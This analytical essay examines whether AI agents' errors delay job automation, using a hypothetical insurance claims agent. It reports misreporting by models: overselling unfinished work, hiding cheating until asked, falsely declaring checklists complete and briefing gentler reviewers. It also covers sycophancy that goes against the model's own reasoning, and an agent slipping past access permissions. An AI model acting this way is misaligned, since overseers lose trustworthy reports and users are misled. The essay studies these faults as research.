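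In August, 61 per cent of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said they had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. A company like this has to deal with both the errors and the lack of a trustworthy way to count them. If an agent's true error rate fell to 1 per cent but the insurer couldn't tell, the handlers would still read every draft. Pan and colleagues found the same difficulty in their interviews, where three quarters of the teams had no benchmark for their own agent. In insurance, a company may learn of a mistake only after it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's treatment.

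Better measurement could therefore end reviews even if the agents did not change. It could also prolong reviews if it showed that the agents were worse than managers thought.

### The rival explanations

*Missing capability* is the most serious rival explanation. If an agent never produces a professional result on some kind of project, its problem there is capability, not reliability. When Mazeika and colleagues classified the failures of early agents on freelance work, the largest group, about 46 per cent, was work of poor quality, and about 36 per cent of failures involved incomplete deliverables. Poor quality sounds mostly like missing ability, while incomplete deliverables could reflect either problem. Epoch's graders likewise found the models stronger on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. Whether a given fault comes from inability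 or from a failure to try is the subject of the next section. For the hardest professional work, then, agents described as unreliable often cannot do the job yet.

*Liability* is only partly a separate explanation from unreliability, because most of it arises from errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Such rulings make each error more expensive, so a company will demand a lower error rate before it stops checking the agent's work.

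Some laws require a person to be involved regardless of the system's error rate. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing treatment as medically unnecessary based on an algorithm alone, and a licensed professional must decide. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions that include contracts and explicit consent. Even where a law requires a person, that person may read little of the case.

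*Integration and data* problems hold back many projects, and a better model would not fix them. Five of the 20 teams studied by Pan and colleagues had to limit what their agent does, or where they use it, because it has to fit old systems with existing security and compliance rules. One team built a layer of substitute tools so that the agent never touches the real ones. Another gives its agent the user's access rights, but has found that the agent can bypass them when a document and a tool have conflicting permissions. Among the surveyed systems for which respondents answered the question, 69 per cent involve confidential data.

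These obstacles can also look like unreliability from outside. If the claims agent cannot open the database with last year's policy changes, it will apply the old exclusions and draft a mistaken refusal. The handler sees an error, and a manager may conclude that the AI is not ready, even though the insurer needs to connect it to the database. Upgrading the model can make matters worse for a while. Pan and colleagues describe teams that had fitted their instructions and tests so closely to one model that switching to a newer one broke the workflow, and one team kept old models running alongside the new ones.

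People disagree about *price* because tasks differ so much in value. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. OpenAI evidently has tasks that are, since Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. At Anthropic's list prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), a claim that takes 200,000 tokens to read and 10,000 to answer costs $2. That is cheap compared with a $10 review, but expensive for sorting an email. Price can therefore rule out the best model for simple, high-volume work, which then has to be done by a cheaper, less reliable one.

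Customers may want a person even when the machine is right. In a December 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, 64 per cent of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a human, and fewer worried about wrong answers. The survey predates every model discussed here, and people's stated preferences often weaken when the quicker option works. But a distressed customer with a flooded house could well still want a person even if the machine stopped making errors.

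*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known rival account, which centres on slow organisations. Both also worked on the reliability study. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and spreading those products through the economy. They argue that the last step goes only as fast as people, companies and institutions can change their habits, and is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. They compare this to electricity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the factory around electric power.

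Unreliability is one obstacle to automation in this account. One of the essay's examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed about two thirds of cases. But Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a long delay even after such faults were fixed, because the insurer would still have to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for what. If they are right, fixing the errors a year earlier might bring displacement forward by much less than a year.

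OpenAI and Epoch did not need decades, but they are unusual because they are young organisations whose staff build or study AI. A large insurer will probably need more time than they did, but less than factories needed to adapt to electricity. Its main obstacle may also change over time, from errors today to its old databases once errors are rare.

### Companies that brought people back

The risk of errors does not always hold automation back, and some companies have cut staff too early. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers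 could always reach a person.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it needed the jobs.

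The Klarna case fits the argument fairly well, since quality fell and the company brought people back. The Australian case is more about a bad forecast of the workload, and the union strongly influenced the outcome. Neither company published an error rate, and reversals are more newsworthy than successful replacements, so two cases can't show how common such reversals are. They do show that unreliability can limit automation after a company has already cut jobs. The company learns from its customers what the workers had been doing, then rehires some of them or hires others. The timing matters considerably to the displaced workers, who would have kept their jobs if the problem had prevented the cuts instead of emerging a year later.

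### Where errors bind and where they do not

Whether unreliability holds automation back depends on the work. Errors are most clearly the main obstacle in routine service and office work with real consequences, such as claims, refunds and account changes. Agents can often do these tasks, but a wrong payment costs money, and no program can quickly check whether a decision is right. The most common violation in the airline tests was a wrong amount of money, the sort of error an insurer fears. Pan and colleagues found that teams relied on expert review in insurance and human resources, though also in software and data analysis. Agents' best scores on business workflows are little above 50 per cent, which suggests that even in this work they still can't handle many of the harder cases.

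In software, whether unreliability holds automation back depends on what tests can check. Anthropic says the payments company Stripe reported that Claude Fable 5 changed code throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Compilers and test suites catch many of the mistakes in such a migration, so a company can tolerate an agent that makes them. The only agent among Pan and colleagues' 20 cases that can explore without a fixed plan also migrates code, and it works inside a sealed test environment. Tests don't show whether new code is well designed, and by that standard a maintainer would still reject about half of Fable 5.2's changes on FrontierCode. Reviewers are still needed to catch these errors of judgement, even though programs already check whether the code runs.

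For open-ended professional work, including research planning, design and much of the freelance market, capability seems to limit automation more than reliability does. Making today's agents more consistent would help only with projects they sometimes get right. But the range of such projects is growing quickly, as Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on freelance projects. Once an agent can sometimes complete a project, reliability becomes the limit.

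Errors hardly limit automation when they do little harm and are easy to spot, as with a basic chart, or when the law or the customer requires a person to do the work. In the first case, companies are already automating the work as fast as their systems and budgets allow. In the second, people keep the work for now, and research that makes agents more reliable will change what the job is like before it changes who does it.

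## Are these faults failures of alignment or of ability?

Suppose the claims agent drafts a refusal of a claim for water damage because the policy excludes floods. The file contains a plumber's report that the damage came from a burst pipe, which the policy covers. The agent may have misunderstood the report, or it may have skipped it because the scan was poor and written a confident refusal anyway. The handler sees the same wrong draft in both cases. A more capable model would probably have understood the report, but capability alone won't stop an agent from skipping pages without saying so. Alignment research might, so whether it would fix the faults depends on how many of them are of this second kind.

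*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, gives a starker example, in which a military drone shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because the soldiers in its training data all wore hats and the civilians did not, and the child was wearing one. The essay calls the drone in the second case misaligned, along with many chatbots that people consider stupid. The argument here depends on which kind of work would remove the fault, whatever the fault is called.

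### Three tests

The simplest test is to ask the agent whether it read everything. If it immediately admits that it skipped the plumber's report, it knew about the omission and did not disclose it. A confession alone is weak evidence, because a sycophantic agent may agree with any hint that it cut a corner, so the handler should also ask about complete drafts. If the agent confesses on 90 per cent of incomplete drafts and 10 per cent of complete ones, it can tell them apart, but if it confesses on 90 per cent of both, it is just being agreeable.

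Another test is whether better instructions or training fix the fault without giving the agent new knowledge. Telling it to list the documents it did not read teaches it nothing about insurance, so if the omissions stop, it could already have avoided them. The results of training are harder to interpret because training can teach skills as well as habits. If a habit is stronger than the instruction, a fault that survives the instruction may still be one of alignment.

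Comparing models of different sizes also helps distinguish failures of ability from failures of alignment. A fault caused by missing ability should become rarer as models grow, but one that training rewards may persist or get worse, because a more capable model is also better at earning the reward. Ideally, the models would differ only in size, but researchers mostly compare new models with old ones, which were also trained differently. If a fault is rarer in the new models, the cause may be either size or training.

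None of these tests requires the agent to have intentions. "Trying" is shorthand for what its training has disposed it to do.

### Overselling

In April 2026 Greenblatt described, for Redwood Research, how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work to him. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits, and to test the result. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

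He saw the same pattern with other problems. When a script for setting up new computers printed errors, the model reported the job as done. In a dataset of multi-step questions, some questions gave away part of their own answer. The model showed him a tidy sample without comment, but named the flaw at once when he asked whether it noticed any issues. Another time, he had a model merge several solutions to a problem. One of them owed its high score to blatant cheating, but the model mentioned this only when asked, so he wasted time tuning the merged version.

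A second AI that reviewed the work caught many of these problems, but far from all. Reviewers sometimes concluded from a write-up that a project had succeeded when it had not, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for that exact form of cheating. Models that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. An insurer that replaced its handlers with a checking agent could have the same trouble, especially if the checker relied on the first agent's summary.

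The quick admissions suggest that the models had the information but did not volunteer it. The evidence from instructions is more mixed. Opus 4.5 often ignored a strongly worded request to be thorough. Greenblatt added a checklist, then a reviewer, then a program that let the model stop only after it had declared the checklist complete, which it sometimes did falsely. Together, these mostly worked, but they made the work slower and more bloated. He estimates that measures tailored to the problem resolved one aspect of it by about 80 per cent and another by about half. None of these measures taught the models anything about their tasks, so even a partial improvement is evidence of misalignment. However, splitting the work into smaller tasks also helped, as one would expect if the models simply lacked ability.

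It is unclear whether Opus 4.6, the newer model, oversold less. It left tasks badly unfinished much less often, but Greenblatt credits most of this to its five-times-larger context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. He also saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6, though he had moved on to harder tasks by then. Other people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells less than Claude but is less competent at loosely specified work. If that is right, overselling does not simply result from a lack of ability.

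All this is one researcher's experience on unusually hard tasks, and he says that many of his examples could be problems of capability. He attributes the faults to training on work that graders cannot fully check, which rewards work that looks finished. He doubts that the models set out to deceive anyone and expects the most noticeable faults to fade fairly quickly.

These faults persisted in October. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated these results. The overstatements could be honest mistakes, since judging an experiment also takes skill. GPT-6 Astra may also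 have made an honest mistake in Epoch's pilot, when it presented the effects of its own badly chosen limit as a discovery. To find out whether these mistakes were honest, someone would have to ask the agents, point by point, what their experiments had established.

### Sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that users had complained that the chatbot praised all their ideas, even plainly harmful ones. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the flattery to a change in training. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.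 The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with users, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The old and new versions had much the same knowledge, but the change in rewards made the new one flatter users more, and restoring the old version removed the worst of the flattery.

Newer models still give in to persistent users. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a user who is certain of something false, for example that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. The simulated user never concedes and finds a new argument at every turn, for up to 25 turns. The tested model counts as having yielded only if it states the falsehood as a general truth in its own voice. Tang and colleagues used 100 questions that assume a false fact and 100 that assume a stereotype:

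| Model | Yielded on facts within 5 turns | Yielded on facts within 25 turns | Yielded on stereotypes within 25 turns | Right answer still in the reasoning when it yielded on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% | reasoning not visible |

The rates for facts include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions on which a model lacked the right answer from the start.

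The last column serves the same purpose as asking the model directly, but the researchers read its reasoning instead. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, then gave in at the twelfth turn. In its reasoning at that turn, it described agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. This was typical of Gemini and DeepSeek, so ignorance explains few of their failures. Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning lacked the right answer half the time, and in those cases the user may have persuaded the model or it may have lost track.

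Training also seems to matter more than knowledge in these results. All four models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to stand by facts. They did not test this by training a model, but they cite 2025 work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm made them more likely to confirm users' false beliefs. Emotional appeals also weakened the models' position in 44 per cent of the turns that used them, compared with 20 per cent for fallacious appeals to logic.

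Few handlers would argue with the claims agent for 25 turns, and the measured rate of yielding depends heavily on how hard the user pushes. When Tang and colleagues used a fixed script, DeepSeek yielded on 20 per cent of facts within five turns, compared with 50 per cent with an adaptive user. Hedrih's *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (2026) describes a study in which researchers kept repeating the same false statement to seven models, which affirmed it in only 0.08 to 12.3 per cent of responses. On climate science, however, UNESCO and University College London found that popular models quickly abandon established facts when users push back, according to BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026).

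The pressure at the claims desk would be subtler. An agent that remembers its handlers might learn that one of them likes to refuse claims. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile of the user raised its tendency to agree too readily by 45 per cent, although the profile removed none of the model's knowledge of the subject. A model may also be too agreeable from the start. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Science* that, on questions about personal problems, AI models endorse the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people do.

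Users cannot easily switch sycophancy off. *Sycophancy is layered* is one person's log of months of daily work with rules against it, some enforced mechanically. Each time the user suppressed one form, another tended to appear. Vendors have more control, but their fixes may not last. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audited ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through 14 long conversations and found plenty of harmful behaviour in updated models too. When the auditors retested the same programming interface two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

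Larger models do not seem to be less sycophantic either. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google compared models of three sizes from one family, and the larger ones repeated users' opinions more. Training on simple made-up examples reduced the effect. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By its measure, newer models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, but their praise follows the user's preferences more strongly than before. The first result is consistent with *SPINE* if the newest models have learned to withstand a brief challenge but not a long argument. If so, a vendor who tests the claims agent by asking "are you sure?" once will miss much of the problem.

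### Invented facts

When the claims agent can't find the date a customer bought a freezer, it may make one up. The agent may lack the ability to find the date, but making one up is a separate fault.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains both why models get facts wrong and why they guess instead of admitting ignorance. A model first learns from a huge collection of text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could use to work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong after this stage. It could still learn to say "I don't know", but most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 per cent sure therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance,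 so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

Their remedy is to tell the model how sure it must be before answering, and to subtract points for mistakes. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At the claims desk, where a review pays for itself once the chance of an error exceeds 5 per cent, *t* would be 95 per cent and a wrong answer would cost 19 points.

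OpenAI's summary of the paper shows how much guessing can raise a model's error rate. On a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly, got 75 per cent wrong and declined to answer 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly, got 26 per cent wrong, about a third as many as o4-mini, and declined 52 per cent. An insurer using the newer model could send the unanswered cases to handlers and check fewer of the rest.

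Knowledge has improved as well. When Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews in 2023, 55 per cent of the references were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented references, though some other recent models still invent them. Errors in specialist subjects and invented names of software packages have become less common but still occur. Better knowledge and a greater willingness to admit ignorance would each produce this trend, so we cannot use it to tell the two causes apart.

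### Inconsistency

An agent that pays a claim on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday has no obvious aim that its training could have got wrong. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measures how much of a model's error comes from this kind of inconsistency. It splits the error into *bias*, which is the same in every run, and *variance*, which changes from run to run, and defines *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance.

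Suppose the correct payment is $1,000. An agent that always pays $900 has a squared error of 10,000, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that pays $900 half the time and $1,100 half the time has the same squared error on each claim, but its payments average $1,000, so the error is all from variance and its incoherence is 1. If an agent pays $1,000 half the time and $800 half the time, its average is $100 too low and each payment is $100 away from that average. Bias and variance contribute equally, so its incoherence is 0.5.

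Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reason and act, the more of their error comes from variance. Larger models were more coherent than small ones on easy tasks, but on the hardest tasks they were no more coherent, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency has barely improved with newer models. Growth alone therefore does not seem to remove inconsistency, which would normally suggest a failure of alignment rather than ability.

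The other tests suggest otherwise. Asking the agent to be consistent helps little, because a single run contains no record of what the other runs would have decided. Running the agent several times and taking the average or majority decision does help. This adds no knowledge, but it is ordinary engineering and doesn't change the agent's aims. Inconsistency is therefore better described as a fault of reliability than of alignment.

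It also differs from sycophancy, although both can make an agent change its answer. Hedrih describes models that switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same false claim, which is mostly variance. In *SPINE*, Tang and colleagues varied the setting that controls how random DeepSeek's wording is. DeepSeek yielded on 91 to 93 per cent of the facts at every setting, which is mostly bias. A majority vote might correct the switching models' answers, but it would only repeat DeepSeek's mistake.

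### Poor judgement

Bad judgement, such as choosing a sloppy method or giving too much weight to a doubtful receipt, is the hardest fault to classify as a failure of alignment or of ability. Greenblatt finds that models make careless choices when their work is hard to check, and that they often barely seem to try on conceptual work and writing. When a hard problem has complicated conditions, they tend to relax them until the answer is worthless. He attributes this partly to not understanding the problem and partly to not bothering to check whether the easier version makes sense.

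None of the three tests works well here, because each requires someone to recognise good judgement. If an agent revises its view after a handler questions it, the new view may be better or merely more agreeable. Developers also cannot easily train for judgement that graders cannot identify. Queen and Zou report that the findings that persist in new models mostly concern preferences and judgement. One of these, the tendency of AI judges to favour their own work, has grown stronger, which is a problem for an insurer that wants the same model to draft and check decisions.

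### How closely are safety and capability linked?

Researchers used to assume that developers would have to give up some performance, time or money to make a system aligned. This loss is called the *alignment tax*. If it is high, companies will be tempted to skip alignment. If it is negative, the aligned system is also the more useful one, and customers will pay for alignment even if they don't care about safety.

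An early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022 to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the training also lowered scores on some standard language tests, although OpenAI reversed most of the drop by mixing in some of the original training data.

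The following year OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave average exam scores of 73.7 per cent before this kind of training and 74.0 per cent afterwards, so the training caused essentially no loss of ability. But it made the model's previously good calibration much worse on a multiple-choice test. Whether a technique brings automation closer depends on which faults it fixes and which it introduces.

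In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) studied how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They collected many models' scores on tests of general capability and used principal component analysis to combine them into one capability score per model, the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose strongly with capability. One common measure of calibration error had little relationship with capability. More capable models had more knowledge useful for making weapons, which made them more dangerous. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety by choosing benchmarks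 that rise with capability.

Correlations like these cannot show that safety research made the models more capable, or the reverse. Richer companies may do more safety research and also build more capable models. The correlations are also from 2024, and many of the models and tests are obsolete.

Queen and Zou provide newer evidence, although they track release dates instead of capability scores. Of their 50 findings, 22 have expired, meaning at most a fifth of the original effect remains. Another 17 have weakened, eight persist and three have strengthened. Findings about sycophancy and deception expired about as often (six of eleven) as findings about reasoning (five of nine), so safety and capability seem to be improving together. But developers are most likely to notice and train away widely cited faults, so an obscure fault in a claims agent may last longer. How long faults last also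 varies widely. Gubailovsky notes that models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the original finding, while a stereotyped way of describing Black women lasted more than three years.

The claim that alignment research cures the faults is therefore strongest for slanted and oversold drafts, and weakest for misread policies and decisions that change from run to run. The table arranges the faults from alignment to ability, with an ordinary slip of skill at the end for comparison:

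| Fault | When asked directly | With better instructions or training | In larger or newer models | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The right answer is often still in the reasoning | Training can cause it or reduce it. Instructions may only change its form | Brief challenges work less often. Praise tailored to the user has grown | Mostly alignment |
| Overselling | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 usually admitted it | Checklists and reviewers help, at a cost | Fewer unfinished tasks, but agents still overstate results | Mostly alignment, though worse near the limits of ability |
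| Invented facts | Some models can say when they do not know | Rewarding honesty about ignorance should reduce guessing | Fake references are rare in leading models. Specialist errors remain | Both: not knowing is ability, bluffing is alignment |
| Poor judgement | A changed answer may be no better | Hard to train, because graders disagree or cannot tell | AI judges favour their own work more | Unclear |
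| Inconsistency | One run cannot reveal the others | Instructions do little. Combining several runs helps | Better on easy tasks, not on the hardest | Reliability, closer to ability |
| Miscounting letters | Asking again does not supply the skill | Practice teaches the skill | Largely gone | Ability |

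## Does alignment research bring the fixes sooner than companies would alone?

Alignment research can probably reduce slanted and oversold drafts, but the company that sells the claims agent also has reasons to reduce them. Suppose the company would need 12 months to fix the overselling alone, and alignment researchers add a tenth to its effort. If progress is proportional to effort, the fix takes 12/1.1, or about 10.9 months, and arrives about a month early. If extra people partly duplicate each other's work, and progress grows only with the square root of effort, the fix arrives about 17 days early.

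Now suppose the vendor has not noticed the overselling and would not start work on a fix for another year. If researchers begin alone, at a tenth of the vendor's pace, the fix arrives about two months sooner. If their first results lead the vendor to start at once, it arrives 13 months sooner. The time saved therefore depends heavily on whether companies are already working on the fault.

Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, so it is not obvious what companies would do "alone". Here, "alone" refers to the work people would do to sell a better product if nobody were also trying to make AI less dangerous. Some researchers have both motives, which complicates the best-documented case.

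### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing a model's answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual version, if two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The first model then answers new requests, and training strengthens whatever earns high scores. Supervised tuning is a simpler alternative, in which people write or select good answers and the model learns to imitate them.

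RLHF helped to produce InstructGPT, whose answers people preferred to those of the ordinary GPT-3, a model about 135 times larger. A smaller model that people prefer is a strong selling point for a vendor. But InstructGPT had supervised tuning as well as RLHF, and the ordinary GPT-3 had neither, so the result doesn't show how far OpenAI could have got with supervised tuning alone.

People worried about the dangers of AI did much of the early work on RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) recounts that he first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He wanted to work on the harder problem of supervising AI whose work people cannot easily judge, but most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that even basic training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical. A first attempt with language models in mid-2017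 did not look promising enough to scale up. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language project in 2019, and a follow-up paper brought the method close to production.

Alignment researchers were thus working on RLHF years before it mattered commercially, early enough for a large speed-up to be possible. Christiano nevertheless thinks the effect was small. He argues that RLHF made little difference to companies' income at first, that supervised tuning worked nearly as well, and that others became more certain to develop RLHF as it became more valuable. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress between 2017 and 2020 by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He also expects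 that faster progress later would have partly made up for any delay, because people who underestimate AI for longer invest more abruptly once they notice it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in little except RLHF. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as about $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that. He also doubted that others were about to develop RLHF themselves. GPT-3 had been out since 2020, and the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up its own RLHF was Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI. He recalled RLHF researchers telling him earlier that the work might well not happen without them. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to do it sooner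 or later.

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had used supervised tuning on good conversations instead of RLHF. As evidence, he cited comparisons of two OpenAI models, which showed a real but modest difference between text-davinci-002, which had supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it to a public that had not noticed how good such models already were. He also thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

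That evidence is weaker than it looks. As another commenter pointed out, OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Both models therefore learned from human ratings, so we can't infer from the modest gap between them what a company without such ratings would have achieved.

Habryka and Christiano ended up closer than the $10 billion figure suggests. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023, broadly counted, at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano was probably happy to accept that, and guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does. If RLHF deserves half the credit, Habryka's estimate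 for RLHF alone is 4 to 8 weeks.

A fair test would give two teams the same base model and the same budget for human labour, with one team using RLHF and the other using only supervised tuning on answers written by people. It would need to compare their worst answers as well as their average ones. One commenter suspected that the two methods differ little in how many good answers they produce but more in how many bad ones they prevent, and that companies decide on releases largely by the bad ones. An insurer deciding whether to drop its reviews would also look largely at the bad answers.

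Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, came close to being such a test, but it cannot settle the dispute either. It insulted and threatened users in February 2023. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF, and concluded that the next-best method produced a chatbot that was not economically viable. Others answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways older models without RLHF had not. Sydney also searched the web, where users were planting text to provoke it.

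The other open question is whether a product team would have invented RLHF. John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and Christiano thinks Schulman would have come up with RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it removed an obstacle to commercial use. If a team with no ties to OpenAI's researchers developed RLHF on its own, that would be good evidence for Christiano's view. Other companies quickly adopted RLHF after ChatGPT, but OpenAI had already shown them that it worked.

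All these estimates are about when very powerful AI arrives, and any one technique has little effect on that date. A technique can have a much larger effect on when a particular fault disappears from products. If companies had begun serious work on RLHF only once chatbots became a business, well-behaved assistants might have arrived several months later, perhaps a year, with supervised tuning partly substituting for RLHF in the meantime. That guess is as rough as Christiano's and Habryka's, but it is about when a fix reaches products, which is what matters to people who check AI's work.

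### What companies would fix anyway

In 2017, only alignment researchers worked on how models behave, but vendors now sell agents to businesses and have large teams working on it too. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, expects companies to put a lot of effort into fixing faults in their models' behavior because these faults also spoil the companies' own research. A flattering AI may endorse a flawed plan for building a better AI, and one that cheats on programming tasks wastes expensive experiments. Product design, business strategy and the search for cancer treatments also need sound ways to judge AI's work. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this because others will help solve problems that alignment researchers need solved. It also means that much of the resulting automation would happen without alignment researchers.

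Carlsmith thinks the effort will succeed more easily in some fields than in others. Progress is easiest to judge where there is a clear score. It is harder to judge in ordinary science, though experiments and proofs help, and hardest in what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people can only think and argue. Progress in claims handling is fairly easy to judge because an insurer has years of records of payments, appeals and complaints, which a vendor can use to train and test an agent.

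Feedback also has to be safe to collect. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a developer who trains an AI to trade with virtual money, then with real money, and learns from the losses. Nobody can safely release a superhuman AI with dangerous aims to test a safety method. The claims agent, like the trading AI, can be tested in use. A wrongful refusal hurts the customer, but the insurer can discover it on appeal, pay the claim and send the file to the vendor. So companies can learn by themselves from most of the errors that keep handlers employed.

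In an appendix to his Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt describes four routes by which companies might fix overselling and sloppiness in their own AI research. The same routes are open to the vendor of a claims agent:

- *Better labels.* Companies collect good data on valuable tasks that are reasonably easy to verify. The vendor could pay experienced handlers to mark thousands of drafts for skipped documents.
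- *Easy scores.* Companies make AI extremely good at work with simple measures of success, and hope that this is enough. The vendor could train the agent to match the payments that auditors approved.
- *Scalable oversight.* Companies use AI to help people judge work that they would struggle to judge unaided. A second model could show the graders which pages a draft ignores.
- *Generalization.* Companies find training methods whose good effects carry over to tasks nobody graded. An agent trained to be candid about programming might then be candid about claims.

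Better labels and easy scores take money and patience but little alignment research, and they may be enough to automate a claims desk. Greenblatt expects neither to help much with work that is hard to check. He thinks scalable oversight would help with part of that work, and that strong generalization could mostly solve the problem, provided the AI is not secretly working against its developers. Alignment researchers have worked on scalable oversight and generalization for years, so their contribution could matter most for work that is hard to check.

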